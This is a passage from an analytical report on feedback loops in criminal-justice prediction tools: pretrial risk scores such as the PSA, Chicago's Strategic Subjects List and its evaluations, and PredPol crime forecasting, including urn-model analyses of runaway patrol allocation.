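The paper calls this a "criminogenic effect" and says that regression discontinuity models confirmed it. But those models set the threshold at 24, 48, 72 or 96 hours spent in jail. This design needs a rule that changes people's treatment at the threshold, and no rule changes anything at the 24th hour in jail. Hours in jail are the treatment itself. Whether someone leaves at hour 23 or hour 25 can depend on whether they have a relative with cash, whether their charge worried the judge, or whether they were still too drunk to be interviewed, and some of these factors also predict a new arrest.

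If jail did its damage gradually, twenty days should be worse than four, but the ratio jumps within a few days and then levels off. Selection would produce this pattern if the people who can't get out quickly were at higher risk from the start. Early damage would also produce it, for instance if people lose their jobs after missing three shifts. The sample of 1.5 million makes the ratio precise but doesn't show which explanation is right.

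Incapacitation complicates every estimate of this kind, because a person in jail can't be arrested in the community. In an invented example, 100 defendants released immediately would have 2 new arrests a month in total. If they were instead held for two months, they would have none during that time, but they would come out worse off and have 2.4 a month after release.

| Months since the bail hearing | New arrests if released at once | New arrests if held for two months |
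|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 12 | 24 | 24 |
| 24 | 48 | about 53 |

Four researchers could draw different conclusions from the same flawless data, depending on when they start and stop counting arrests. One who stopped at two months would conclude that detention prevents crime. At one year, the prevented and added arrests cancel out, so detention would seem to have no effect. At two years, it has caused about five extra arrests. A researcher who started counting on the day of each person's release would find harm from the beginning, because 2.4 arrests a month is more than 2.

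Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson studied misdemeanour cases in Harris County, Texas. Their figures count from the bail hearing, so they already allow for the offences prevented by holding people in jail. *Danger Ahead* (Koepke and Robinson, 2018) reports that detention there raised the share of defendants facing new felony charges within a year by more than 30 per cent. It also reports a simulation of what would have happened if the county had released everyone given the lowest bail, $500. Between 2008 and 2013, the county would have released 40,000 more people, who would have committed 1,600 fewer felonies and 2,400 fewer misdemeanours, or about 10 fewer offences for every 100 people released. The simulation covered only people given the lowest bail, and the balance could easily be different for people facing serious charges.

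### How a guilty plea enters the next score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) forecasts missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests. Its point weights are public, so anyone can work out how time in jail affects a later score. The weights below are for new arrests and come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

Suppose police arrest a 24-year-old man with no record for a minor theft. In one version, the judge releases him, he attends his hearings, and the prosecutor drops the weak case. In the other, he can't pay his bail, spends 30 days in jail, and pleads guilty to a misdemeanour in return for a 30-day sentence he has already served. A year later, police arrest him again, and an officer fills in the risk assessment form.

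| Factor | Possible points | Released, case dropped | Detained, pleaded guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | 2 | 0 | 2 |
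| **Total** | **up to 13** | **0** | **3** |
| **Category, from 1 to 6** | | **1** | **3** |

Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), officers are to count a sentence of "credit for time served" if it was for 14 days or more, whether the person served the days before or after the judge imposed it. Days spent in jail for failing to pay bail can therefore count as an earlier sentence, which adds two points, twice as many as the conviction.

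Koepke and Robinson reproduce the data used to build the PSA, in which 10 per cent of people in category 1 and 23 per cent of people in category 3 had a new arrest. The guilty plea has therefore more than doubled the man's predicted risk of a new arrest. Part of that increase could be correct if jail made him more likely to offend, but the rest is an error. The developers set the weight for a conviction using data on everyone with a conviction, and most of those people were convicted for reasons other than being unable to afford bail. In a case like his, an officer can infer less about the man from the conviction than usual.

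The same formula also limits the damage. The factors for misdemeanours, felonies and jail sentences are yes-or-no questions, so a second guilty plea of the same kind adds no points. Further misdemeanour pleas can't raise the score of someone who already has a misdemeanour conviction and a short jail sentence. Unlike the invented tool at the start of this report, the PSA counts an earlier arrest only if the charge is still pending or ended in conviction, so heavier policing can raise scores only through those charges.

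Release can also raise the man's next score. Suppose he goes home, forgets one hearing, and then has his case dropped. The missed hearing puts him in category 2 for new arrests. On the separate scale for missed court dates, it adds two points and puts him in category 3, where the forecast is 20 per cent. The guilty plea would have put him only in category 2 on that scale, at 15 per cent. If police arrest him for something new while the first case is still open, the pending charge adds three points for new arrests, as many as the plea and the jail sentence together. He couldn't get either kind of points in jail, because officers don't count a court date missed in custody, and a charge counts as pending only if the person was living in the community when the new offence allegedly took place.

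Detention adds points by increasing convictions and prevents points by reducing missed court dates and pending charges. Which effect is larger depends on how many detained people plead guilty who would otherwise have gone free, and on how many released people miss court or are charged again. The point tables don't contain those numbers, but they do show that the feedback loop doesn't require retraining, since the PSA's weights stay the same while the man's record changes. The basic theory of retraining leaves out this kind of memory, in which past decisions affect later scores.

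### Outcomes nobody can observe

The manual defines the PSA's outcomes only for people on pretrial release, so agencies can check the tool only on people whom judges released.

Suppose the highest category contains 100 defendants, 40 of whom would miss court if the judge released them all. The judge jails 60 and releases the 40 who look most reliable because they have a job or a parent who came to court. Of those 40, 12 miss court. An analyst who compares the forecast of 40 per cent with the observed 30 per cent concludes that the tool overestimates the risk, although the forecast was right for the full hundred. This effect works against the self-fulfilling one, at least in the accuracy figures, because the more carefully judges choose whom to release from the top category, the more the tool appears to overestimate that category's risk.

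An increase in missed court dates after a reform can be misread in a similar way. Sloan and colleagues note that Stevenson found more missed dates and more pretrial crime in Kentucky after the state adopted risk scores. Some increase is to be expected whenever judges release more people, even if no one's behavior changes.

### Zombie predictions

Koepke and Robinson describe another way a pretrial score can go wrong. Developers fit a tool to cases from years when courts sent no reminders and held many people on small bail amounts. A court then adopts the tool together with a package of reforms, but the tool's forecasts still reflect conditions before the reforms. They call these forecasts "zombie predictions".

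A New York City experiment that they cite gives a sense of how much a score could overstate risk. Simple text messages cut missed court dates by 21 per cent, and more informative ones by 26 per cent. If a defendant's risk of missing court was correctly forecast at 40 per cent, a 26 per cent cut would lower it to about 30 per cent. The outdated forecast could then do harm by becoming self-fulfilling. In their example, a single mother who needed only a phone call gets a curfew and monthly appointments with a supervising officer, can't keep up with them, and misses some of her court dates.

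The evidence comes from Colorado, which released a revised statewide tool in October 2012 and passed a broad bail reform in May 2013. The figures for the highest-risk category were far below the forecasts.

| Highest-risk category, Colorado tool | Forecast | Denver 2013 | Denver 2014 | Mesa 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a court date | 49% | 20% | 23% | 15% |
| New offence | 42% | 18% | 20% | 28% |

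The reform is not an obvious explanation for this large gap. Denver's 2013 figures cover months both before and after the new law, yet the gap was already there that year and didn't widen in 2014. The selection described above could explain some of the gap if Denver's judges had become more selective about whom they released from the top category. It can't easily explain the gap in the lowest category, where judges presumably detain few people and the rate of new offences in Denver was also less than half the forecast. Officers in Denver may also have scored people differently from the developers. They put 20 to 23 per cent of defendants in the top category, when the developers had expected 8 per cent, and a category that includes so many more people probably includes some who are lower-risk.

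The PSA's validation data partly support the idea. In the top category for missed court dates, the forecast rate was 40 per cent and the actual rate was 30 per cent. The forecasts for new arrests were close. In the top category, the forecast was 55 per cent and the actual rate was 52 per cent, while in category 4 the tool underestimated new arrests. Reminders should improve attendance more than they reduce crime, so this pattern fits the argument better than Colorado's does.

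Old data can also make a tool understate risk. *The Hidden Costs of Pretrial Detention Revisited* reports that the share of released Kentucky defendants who missed court rose from 13 per cent in the years before the state adopted the PSA in 2013 to 20 per cent afterwards, while the share released stayed at 74 per cent. The paper attributes the rise to a trend that began before the PSA was adopted. A tool fitted to the earlier years would have understated the later risk by about a third. Koepke and Robinson are right that pretrial tools describe the past, but whether that makes the tools too harsh depends on what has changed since.

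They recommend that courts use recent, local data and keep comparing forecasts with outcomes. This would remove the lag, but it is also retraining, so the new score would absorb any arrests that the old one caused, as described in the previous section. A tool that never changes at least keeps a record of what risk looked like before anyone acted on its scores. An agency could get both benefits by refitting the tool and still running the old version without showing judges its scores, although a growing difference between the two would still need explaining.

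### The case for keeping the scores

Judges predict risk with or without a tool. Viljoen and colleagues cite research that found unaided impressions of dangerousness less accurate than judgements made with a validated instrument. They also suggest that a low score can give a judge political cover for releasing someone. Sloan and colleagues describe work by Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), who calculated that crime would fall if courts released the same number of people but chose them by algorithm.

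Abolishing the PSA would leave the feedback loop in place. A judge without a score still sees the conviction that the 24-year-old accepted to get out of jail, and will probably hold it against him. The weight given to that conviction would be unpublished and would differ from one judge to the next. The loop with a score should therefore be compared with the loop without one, and the Kentucky and Travis County results suggest that the difference is small for most defendants.

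But the same results weaken the case for the benefits. Kleinberg's calculation assumes that courts follow the algorithm, and Kentucky's judges mostly didn't. Sloan and colleagues found no rise in violent rearrests in Travis County and only weak evidence of a rise of about one percentage point in non-violent ones, so the scores there seem to have done modest good for two months and little harm. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supports courts that use the PSA, says on its website that the tool "in combination with other pretrial improvements" is associated with better outcomes. If a court introduces reminders and a score in the same year, that statement would be true even if only the reminders improved outcomes.

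### A rough estimate of the loop's strength

The figures above come from different places and populations, so combining them gives only a rough inference. Kentucky's recommendations changed the release rate by 4 percentage points. In Harris County, each 100 people held on the lowest bail later committed about 10 more offences than they would have if released. Multiplying the two gives 0.4 extra offences per 100 defendants scored. If a difference of two PSA categories, which was 13 points of forecast risk in the worked example, changes detention by the same 4 points, the slope of the reaction function is 0.4 divided by 13, or about 0.03.

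The invented county in the previous section had a slope of 0.5, and repeated retraining doubled its score. With a slope of 0.03, the score would settle about 3 per cent above the rate without feedback. An agency would not notice an error that small among the other things that change arrest rates.

Several of these inputs could be badly wrong. The 4 points are a net figure, so if Kentucky's judges also jailed some high scorers because of their scores, the true response was stronger. If incapacitation cancels the later harm, as it does at one year in the example with 100 defendants, the slope through new offending is zero, leaving only the route through convictions. An average is also a poor guide to the 24-year-old, whose forecast rose from 10 to 23 per cent because of one guilty plea.

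The estimate is most sensitive to how often judges follow the recommendations. If Kentucky's judges had followed every one, release would have changed by 37 points, and the same arithmetic gives a slope of 0.28 and a retrained score about 40 per cent too high. A legislature could bring about full compliance by making the recommendations binding, without changing the formula. Kentucky's recommendations favoured release, so the stronger loop would mostly have helped low scorers stay out of jail and out of trouble. In a state whose matrix recommended detention for everyone in the top categories, the loop would affect high scorers instead, and the accuracy figures would reveal little of this because the people affected would be in jail.

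## Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence

Chicago started its Strategic Subjects List to predict who would become a homicide victim, so that police could intervene first. Unlike Kentucky's judges, who received a recommendation with each risk score and mostly ignored it, Chicago's police commanders received little advice on what to do with the list of names. The clearest effect evaluators found was on arrests.

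### How the police compiled the list

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology based version 1.0 of the model on the sociologist Andrew Papachristos's idea that people who commit crimes with violent associates are in more danger themselves. Suppose police arrest Adam and Ben together, and someone later kills Ben. Adam then has a first-degree link to a homicide victim, and anyone else arrested with Adam has a second-degree link. The model used only a count of each person's links over five years, with more weight on recent ones. For people with many links, it produced risks thousands of times that of the general public. These figures came more from the shape of the fitted curve than from evidence, so the developers capped them at "500+".

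Each of the 22 police districts was supposed to get its 20 highest scorers, plus everyone at the cap. Headquarters staff then added and removed names using their own intelligence, and on 26 March 2013 the department issued a list of 426 people.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the list's first year for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). They interviewed commanders or their deputies in every district and watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders account for crime in their areas. In about two thirds of the presentations, nobody mentioned the list. Senior officers gave guidance about it in fewer than one in five, and some of that guidance was to stop arresting listed people for minor offences and look for ways to detain them for longer.

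Most districts decided to contact people on the list. Some sent officers to people's homes, others told officers to approach any listed people they noticed, and a few did both. Only one district had a formal programme, in which the commander and a worker from a non-profit visited people to warn them of the danger and offer services. The programme covered less than 5 per cent of the list. Saunders and colleagues doubted whether the pilot should count as a prevention strategy.

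### What happened to the people on it

The department would not assign people to the list at random. If the list had included only the highest scorers, up to its cap, the evaluators could have used a regression discontinuity design, but changes made at headquarters left some high scorers off and put some lower scorers on. The resulting overlap in scores let the evaluators compare listed people with similar unlisted people instead.

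The researchers started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim. They estimated each person's probability *p* of being put on the list from their score, age, arrests and other records, and gave each unlisted person a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*). Someone with an even chance of being listed counts as one person, and someone with a 1 per cent chance counts as about a hundredth of a person. Most of the unlisted people resembled the listed people so little that the weighted group held only as much information as 273 equally weighted people.

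The two groups then matched closely on age and past arrests. The listed people still had higher average scores (269 against 209) and more second-degree links. The evaluators adjusted for both in a regression, but could not adjust for whatever headquarters knew when it changed the names. If staff added a man because they had heard he was planning to shoot someone, he would be more likely to be arrested for a shooting with or without the list.

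The estimates below compare listed people with the weighted group over one year. The ranges are 95 per cent intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Listed people relative to comparison group | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.4 to 1.7 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.3 to 3.9 |
| Arrested for a murder | 1.57 | 0.6 to 3.9 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.2 to 6.7 |

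Only the result for shooting arrests is statistically significant. The ranges are too wide to establish Saunders and colleagues' conclusion that listing made people neither more nor less likely to become victims. Listing could have halved a person's risk of being shot or raised it by half, and the study would probably not have detected either change.

Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice*, drawing on reporting by The Verge, describes Robert McDaniel, one of the first people on the list, whose record consisted of marijuana possession and illegal gambling. The article attributes the violence against him to his listing. A police visit could plausibly endanger a man, for instance if neighbours decide he is an informer. The forecast that he would become a victim would then be self-fulfilling in the full sense. The evaluation can't rule out that this happened, but a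 single case isn't enough to show how often.

The citywide analysis found no effect either. Homicides fell by about four a month after the list came out, but the evaluators found falls at least as large when they repeated the analysis with false start dates in the preceding six months, so the decline had begun before the list. Three of the 426 listed people were among the city's 405 homicide victims that year, so even an intervention that protected everyone on the list would have prevented less than 1 per cent of the deaths.

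### What nine arrests can settle

The ratio of 2.88 is based on nine people on the list who were arrested for a shooting, compared with five in the matched group. A count of nine commonly varies by about three in either direction by chance. The evaluators also tested five outcomes, including a combined measure of any involvement. A simple correction for multiple tests would raise the *p*-value from about 0.01 to about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

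The gap in the raw counts is also smaller than the headline ratio of 2.88. The rate was 2.1 per cent among the listed people (nine of 426) and 1.8 per cent in the other group (five of 273), or 1.2 per cent if that weighted group is scaled up to 426. The listed people's rate is less than twice the other group's on either calculation, so much of the 2.88 comes from the regression adjustment. The adjusted figure may still be right, but it depends on a statistical model fitted to very few events.

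If the difference is real, it may be because officers had more contact with listed people and so caught more of them. Listed people were about 50 per cent more likely to have a contact card, the form an officer fills in after stopping or speaking to someone. Some of that increase may be because officers recorded more of their contacts, since commanders had asked for contact and this gave officers a reason to record it.

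The evaluators tested this explanation with a mediation analysis, which splits an association into the part that runs through an intermediate step, in this case recorded contact with police, and the remainder. Being on the list was associated with more contact (a coefficient of 0.41), but contact was barely associated with shooting arrests (0.024). Multiplying the two gives about 0.01 for the part that runs through contact, compared with a remainder of 1.06. So the extra stops and visits don't seem to account for the extra arrests.

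Statisticians call the remainder a "direct effect", which can be misleading because it includes everything except recorded contact: detectives looking through the list, knowledge at headquarters that the weighting missed, and any real increase in shootings not caused by recorded contact. The method also assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both contact and arrest, which is doubtful when officers choose whom to stop.

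The police told the evaluators their own explanation, which was that officers looked at people on the list as possible suspects after a shooting. This would be a detection effect, but it would come from detectives' desk work instead of street patrols, so it would not appear in the contact records. This explanation fits the mediation result well, but so does the possibility that headquarters had put likely shooters on the list.

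The dates of the shootings could have helped, because the list can't have caused a shooting that happened before it existed. But the records included dates for only five of the nine. Four of those five came after the list and one before, much the same split as among unlisted people arrested for shootings.

Saunders and colleagues doubt that the list led to more shootings. They heard of no surge in shootings in their interviews or at the meetings. If listed people had been in more gunfights, they might also have become victims more often, but they did not. The lack of reports is weak evidence, because commanders rarely discussed the list at all and half a dozen extra shootings spread over 22 districts in a year would be easy to miss. The victim data are better evidence, but the estimates are imprecise. Detection is still the more likely explanation, mainly because the police described doing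 it, but nine arrests are too few to rule out the alternatives.

Even if detectives used the list this way, it may not have made them more accurate. The paper suggests that the programme "may have improved justice by identifying more perpetrators". That would be true if the listed suspects were guilty. But if detectives started from the list and stopped at the first plausible name, some of the extra arrests would be mistakes. The study followed people only as far as arrest, so it can't show whether they were.

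### When an arrest counts as a correct forecast

Version 1.0 forecast who would become a homicide victim. Police record a killing whether or not they have been watching the victim, so closer watching can't make that forecast look more accurate. The list's measured effect was on arrests for shootings, which depend on whom detectives suspect. The list had not been designed to predict those arrests, so the effect could not have made the original model look more accurate.

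Later versions lost this protection because their developers changed the predicted outcome to whether someone would become a "party to violence", meaning a victim or an offender. For the last version, the Chicago Police Department defined this on its website as becoming "a victim or arrestee in a shooting or homicide" within 18 months. Under that definition, if a detective picks a suspect from the list and arrests him, the arrest counts as a correct prediction.

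This matters for the best-known claim about the list's accuracy, that 29 per cent of the 400 highest-ranked people went on to be involved in gun violence over 18 months. Saunders and colleagues repeat this figure from a 2015 conference talk but don't say how the speakers defined involvement. The figure very probably included arrests, because the department's later definition uses the same 18-month period and police usually identify a shooter in their records by arresting someone.

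The 2013 results give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. If listing multiplied shooting arrests by 2.88, it caused about six of the nine arrests. At the same rate, 400 people would have about eight extra arrests in 18 months. The claim that 29 per cent were involved in violence implies 116 people, so removing eight would lower the figure to 27 per cent. The inflation could have been larger once more officers had access to the scores, and there would be none if the developers had tested the model on years before anyone used it. On this evidence, most of the accuracy was probably real. Separate figures for victims and arrestees would settle the question, because listing could inflate only the arrests in this way.

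The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) seemed to support the claim. Using data the city had released, it found that over a third of people with the maximum score of 500 were involved in a shooting or murder in 2016. But those scores used records up to the end of July 2016, so some of the shootings happened before the scores were calculated and helped to raise them. The Times estimated that being shot added about 20 points and judged the overall effect small, though 20 points would be enough to move someone from 480 to 500.

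The police made the much stronger claim that a list of just over 1,000 people included three quarters of that year's shooting victims and 80 per cent of those arrested for shootings. RAND's *Pitfalls of Predictive Policing* (2016) reports this claim and notes that nobody had independently verified it. The Times found that the 1,400 highest scorers accounted for less than a fifth of the city's gun violence. The share of arrestees on the list is an especially poor test of its accuracy, because it rises whenever detectives look for suspects there.

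### From 426 names to 400,000 scores

In *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016), the Chicago Police Department accepted that the pilot had shown no benefit in its first months but called the findings outdated. By then it was using version 5, which it described as more than three times as accurate as version 1. The developers had found that a person's own recent history predicted violence better than links to victims did.

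| | Version 1 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | List issued March 2013 | By August 2016 | From January 2019 |
| Main inputs | Arrests shared with homicide victims | Age at latest arrest, times shot or assaulted, arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, gang affiliation | As version 5, without drug arrests and gang affiliation |
| Result | 426 names | Score from 0 to 500 | One of five risk tiers |
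| People scored | Names chosen from those with links | About 399,000 | About 314,000 |

The department scored so many people that the scores no longer identified a small group. It said people came to its attention at a score of 250. Posadas (2017), in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, counted 287,404 people above that level, in a city with about 12,000 police officers. She also found that age alone explained roughly 89 per cent of the variation in scores.

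The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) is the fullest official account of the list. It found that neither the department nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5, so the claim of threefold accuracy had no outside check. Everyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence, got a score, but people who had been shot and never arrested did not. This was a strange omission, because the tool was meant to find future victims and being shot was among the model's strongest predictors.

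The advisory also documents how the scores were used in enforcement. In March 2015, officers began referring to them in arrest reports. A score was one of ten possible criteria for a programme in which police and prosecutors sought to "detain, convict, and incarcerate" repeat offenders. The sheriff's office had access to the scores, and the police sometimes sent them to prosecutors. The department maintained on its website that the last version was never used in enforcement decisions, but the written order for the prosecution programme still mentioned the list in August 2019.

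By then every district used preventive visits, and under the department's rules, even these could lead to harsher charges at a person's next arrest. The scores counted arrests whether or not they led to convictions, so a man could get a high score partly from a case that prosecutors had dropped, receive a visit because of that score, and then face a more serious charge at his next arrest. This resembles the route through guilty pleas in the pretrial system, except that it doesn't require a conviction.

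Officers had little information to correct the impression that everyone on the list was a criminal. About 16 per cent of people with a version 5 score were confirmed gang members, but one district commander put the share of members and associates at 95 per cent, and an intelligence officer said it was everyone. In a later talk, *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, Hollywood recalled that the list had become known as the "bad guy list", although the models mainly predicted victims. He also pointed out that people are at risk of being shot for very different reasons, so an officer can't tell from a score alone how to help. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) developed another model of gun violence risk in Chicago, which they intended from the start to use for referring men to a preventive social service programme.

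The scores could in principle have created a feedback loop, because a new arrest for violence would raise a person's next score. But the department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so people who had stayed out of trouble kept their old scores and people first arrested in that period had none. The lack of updates prevented earlier scores from affecting later ones during that time, but it also left officers with information that was eventually more than two years old.

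The department told the Chicago Office of Inspector General in August 2019 that it would end the programme, and did so on 1 November, a month after its $3.8 million in federal grants ran out. It had made no plan to pay for the model without the grants, and it had still not received the algorithm from the university that ran it when the programme ended.

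## Crime maps that send patrols to places

Chicago's police left the scores on their list unchanged for over two years, but software that ranks places often recalculates its forecasts every day. This gives a feedback loop many more chances to build. The best-known product is PredPol. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) reports that almost sixty American cities used it in 2015. PredPol divides a city into squares about 150 metres across and selects the few with the highest expected crime. Officers patrol those squares when they are not answering calls.

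Critics fear a feedback loop in which police send officers to a street that the map rates as high-risk, the officers record offences there that would have gone unrecorded on another street, and the extra records raise the street's risk score.

PredPol's developers adapted its formula from models of earthquake aftershocks. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the expected rate of crime in square *n* at time *t* as

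*λ*<sub>n</sub>(*t*) = *μ*<sub>n</sub> + Σ *θω*e<sup>−*ω*(*t* − *t*<sub>i</sub>)</sup>

The background rate *μ*<sub>n</sub> comes from the past year's crimes in the square. The sum runs over earlier crimes, at times *t*<sub>i</sub>, each of which adds a temporary increase that fades at rate *ω*. On average, each crime leads to *θ* further crimes. The formula has no term for where officers patrolled. If a force includes the offences its officers discover in the data, each one raises the square's forecast sharply for a short time and slightly for a year.

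### Two areas and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls.

1. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random and puts it back. A red ball means a day in area A, and a black ball means a day in area B.
2. If the officer discovers a crime, a ball of that day's colour goes into the urn.
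3. The next morning's draw uses the new mix of balls.

The balls stand for the crime record. Nobody records anything in the area the officer did not visit.

If an officer is equally likely to discover a crime in either area, the share of patrols going to A settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and early luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, so nearly all recorded crime may end up in one of two identical areas.

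Now suppose a visit to A turns up a crime 10 per cent of the time and a visit to B 11 per cent of the time. The correct share of patrols for B is 11/21, or 52.4 per cent, and B receives that share of the new balls when the urn starts out even. But once B holds 52.4 per cent of the urn, it gets more visits as well as more crime per visit, so it receives 54.8 per cent of the new balls. B's share of new balls always exceeds its share of existing ones, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run every patrol goes to B.

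The proof does not establish how long this takes. The pace can be estimated by ignoring chance variation, in which case the number of black balls grows in proportion to the number of red balls raised to the power 1.1. The figures below are for an urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour.

| Crimes discovered so far | Share of patrols going to B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| About 350 | 52% |
| About 14,000 | 60% |
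| About 310,000 | 67% |
| About 24 million | 75% |

A police district that discovered 1,000 crimes a year would need about three centuries to send two thirds of its patrols to B. When the areas are this similar, the runaway happens too slowly to matter, because each new ball changes the mix in the urn less as the urn fills.

Discarding old data makes patrols concentrate faster. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. They removed each ball from the urn with a probability of 1 per cent per round, which is roughly what happens when software trains only on recent records. In proportion to crime, the busier neighbourhood should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share moved towards 100 per cent. They report similar results when no balls are removed. However, the calculation used for the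 table gives the busier neighbourhood only about 70 per cent of patrols after 1,000 days in that case.

Real software can also concentrate patrols faster than the urn model does. If an area has 40 per cent of the balls, the officer in the model visits it on 40 per cent of days. But PredPol sends directed patrols only to the top-ranked squares, so a square just below the cut-off gets none.

### Why reports from the public weaken the loop

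Most police records start with a call from the public. In the urn model, these reports add balls for both areas every day, wherever the officer is, which stops the neglected area's share from shrinking to nothing. But the officer still discovers crimes only in the area visited, so the total remains skewed towards that area.

Ensign and colleagues work out where the urn settles when reports match the true crime rates. If *s* is the quieter area's true share of crime, its long-run share of patrols is

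*x* = (1 + *κ*)/2 − √[((1 + *κ*)/2)² − *sκ*]

Here *κ* is the weight on reported crimes times the sum of the two crime rates, divided by the product of the weight on discovered crimes and the difference between the two rates. When *κ* is large, *x* is close to the correct share *s*. When reports carry no weight, *κ* is zero and so is *x*. The formula gives these results for the areas with rates of 10 and 11 per cent.

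| Weight on discovered crimes | Long-run share of patrols going to B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 91% |
| 90% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 0% | 52% (correct) |

The error grows as the difference between the areas' crime rates grows. With rates of 10 and 30 per cent and equal weights, the busier area gets 82 per cent of patrols when it should get 75. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports never remove the error entirely, and that it is worst where prediction would be most useful, since police have little need of a map if crime is the same everywhere. Even so, an error of seven percentage points is small compared with sending every patrol to one place.

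The size of the error therefore depends largely on how many records come from patrols. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites earlier research in which victims or witnesses made about 80 per cent of crime reports and police at the scene made about 6 per cent. With a mix like that, the error for the two similar areas would be well under one percentage point. Records of drug possession are more likely to come from patrols, because the offence usually has no victim to call the police.

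### Discounting what patrols discover

Ensign and colleagues propose, as a repair, discarding discovered crimes at random, more often in places where a patrol was more likely to be sent. Suppose two areas have equal crime, and an officer goes to A on 90 per cent of days and to B on the rest, discovering 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The software ignores 90 per cent of the crimes from A and 10 per cent of those from B, which leaves nine from each.

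In the urn, the officer draws a second ball after discovering a crime and adds a new one only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. If A's share of the balls is *x*, the chance of adding a ball for A is *x* × *λ*<sub>A</sub> × (1 − *x*), and for B it is (1 − *x*) × *λ*<sub>B</sub> × *x*. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) is the same in both, so the officer adds balls for A and B in proportion to their true crime rates. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample. Reports from the public do not need this correction because they do not depend on where the officer went.

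A police force could filter its data in this way without changing the software. Ensign and colleagues tried this with PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated runs of a year each. Without the filter, the forecasts fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the correct shares. With it, they still fluctuated, but around the correct shares.

They tested the repair only in simulation. A force that wanted to adopt it would run into several of its assumptions:

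- **Equal detection.** The method assumes that an hour of patrol uncovers crime in proportion to how much there is. If officers search more people per hour in A than in B, the filter leaves that difference in the data. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the repair may fail when discovered and reported crimes do not track true crime.
- **A known chance of a patrol everywhere.** The filter corrects for unequal chances but cannot restore crimes from squares that no officer visited. A force using a top-twenty map would have to send some patrols elsewhere at random.
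- **Separate records.** The database has to show whether an officer or a member of the public brought each crime to light.
- **Plenty of data.** In the example with 100 discovered crimes, the filter discards 82.
- **No deterrence.** The model treats crime rates as fixed, although police send patrols in order to lower them.

A police force can avoid most of these difficulties by forecasting only the crimes that the public reports and leaving out those that officers discover. PredPol says it does not use arrests, drug offences or traffic citations, according to *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021). This exclusion matters a great deal for the most cited evidence of a feedback loop.

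### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. This simulation used old records and did not direct any patrols. The Markup (2021), a news outlet, also notes that the study involved no actual predictions.

The researchers estimated where drug use happens by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics. Estimated use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but recorded drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many arrests as the areas outside them. Run for each day of 2011, the algorithm flagged places that were already over-represented in the arrest records. If police had followed its predictions, Black residents would have experienced targeted policing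 at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

This result shows the algorithm reproducing an existing pattern of enforcement. It does not involve a feedback loop, because patrols to the flagged squares changed nothing in the data. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation in which each flagged square recorded 20 per cent more crime that day, and the extra crimes went into later forecasts. The gap between forecasts for flagged and unflagged squares was wider than in the first run.

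The 20 per cent increase was an assumption, so the simulation shows what would happen if patrols discovered extra crime, not whether they do. Its feedback loop is also milder than the urn model's. The increase applied to crimes already in Oakland's records, so it could raise a square's count by at most 20 per cent. In the urn model, new records from a neglected area can fall to zero.

Some critics questioned the estimates of drug use, which place users at home when they may buy or use drugs elsewhere. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that the feedback result would hold even if those estimates were wrong. That is correct, because the second simulation does not use them. PredPol's objection is harder to answer. The study shows what could happen if a police force trained the software on drug records, but the company says its customers' forecasts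 do not use such records.

### What the patrol trials could detect

Mohler and colleagues tested the algorithm in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Two of the researchers co-founded PredPol and three others sat on its board of advisors, according to the paper's acknowledgements. Each day, the algorithm and a crime analyst each chose squares for patrol, and officers received one of the two sets at random. The two maps looked alike, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report.

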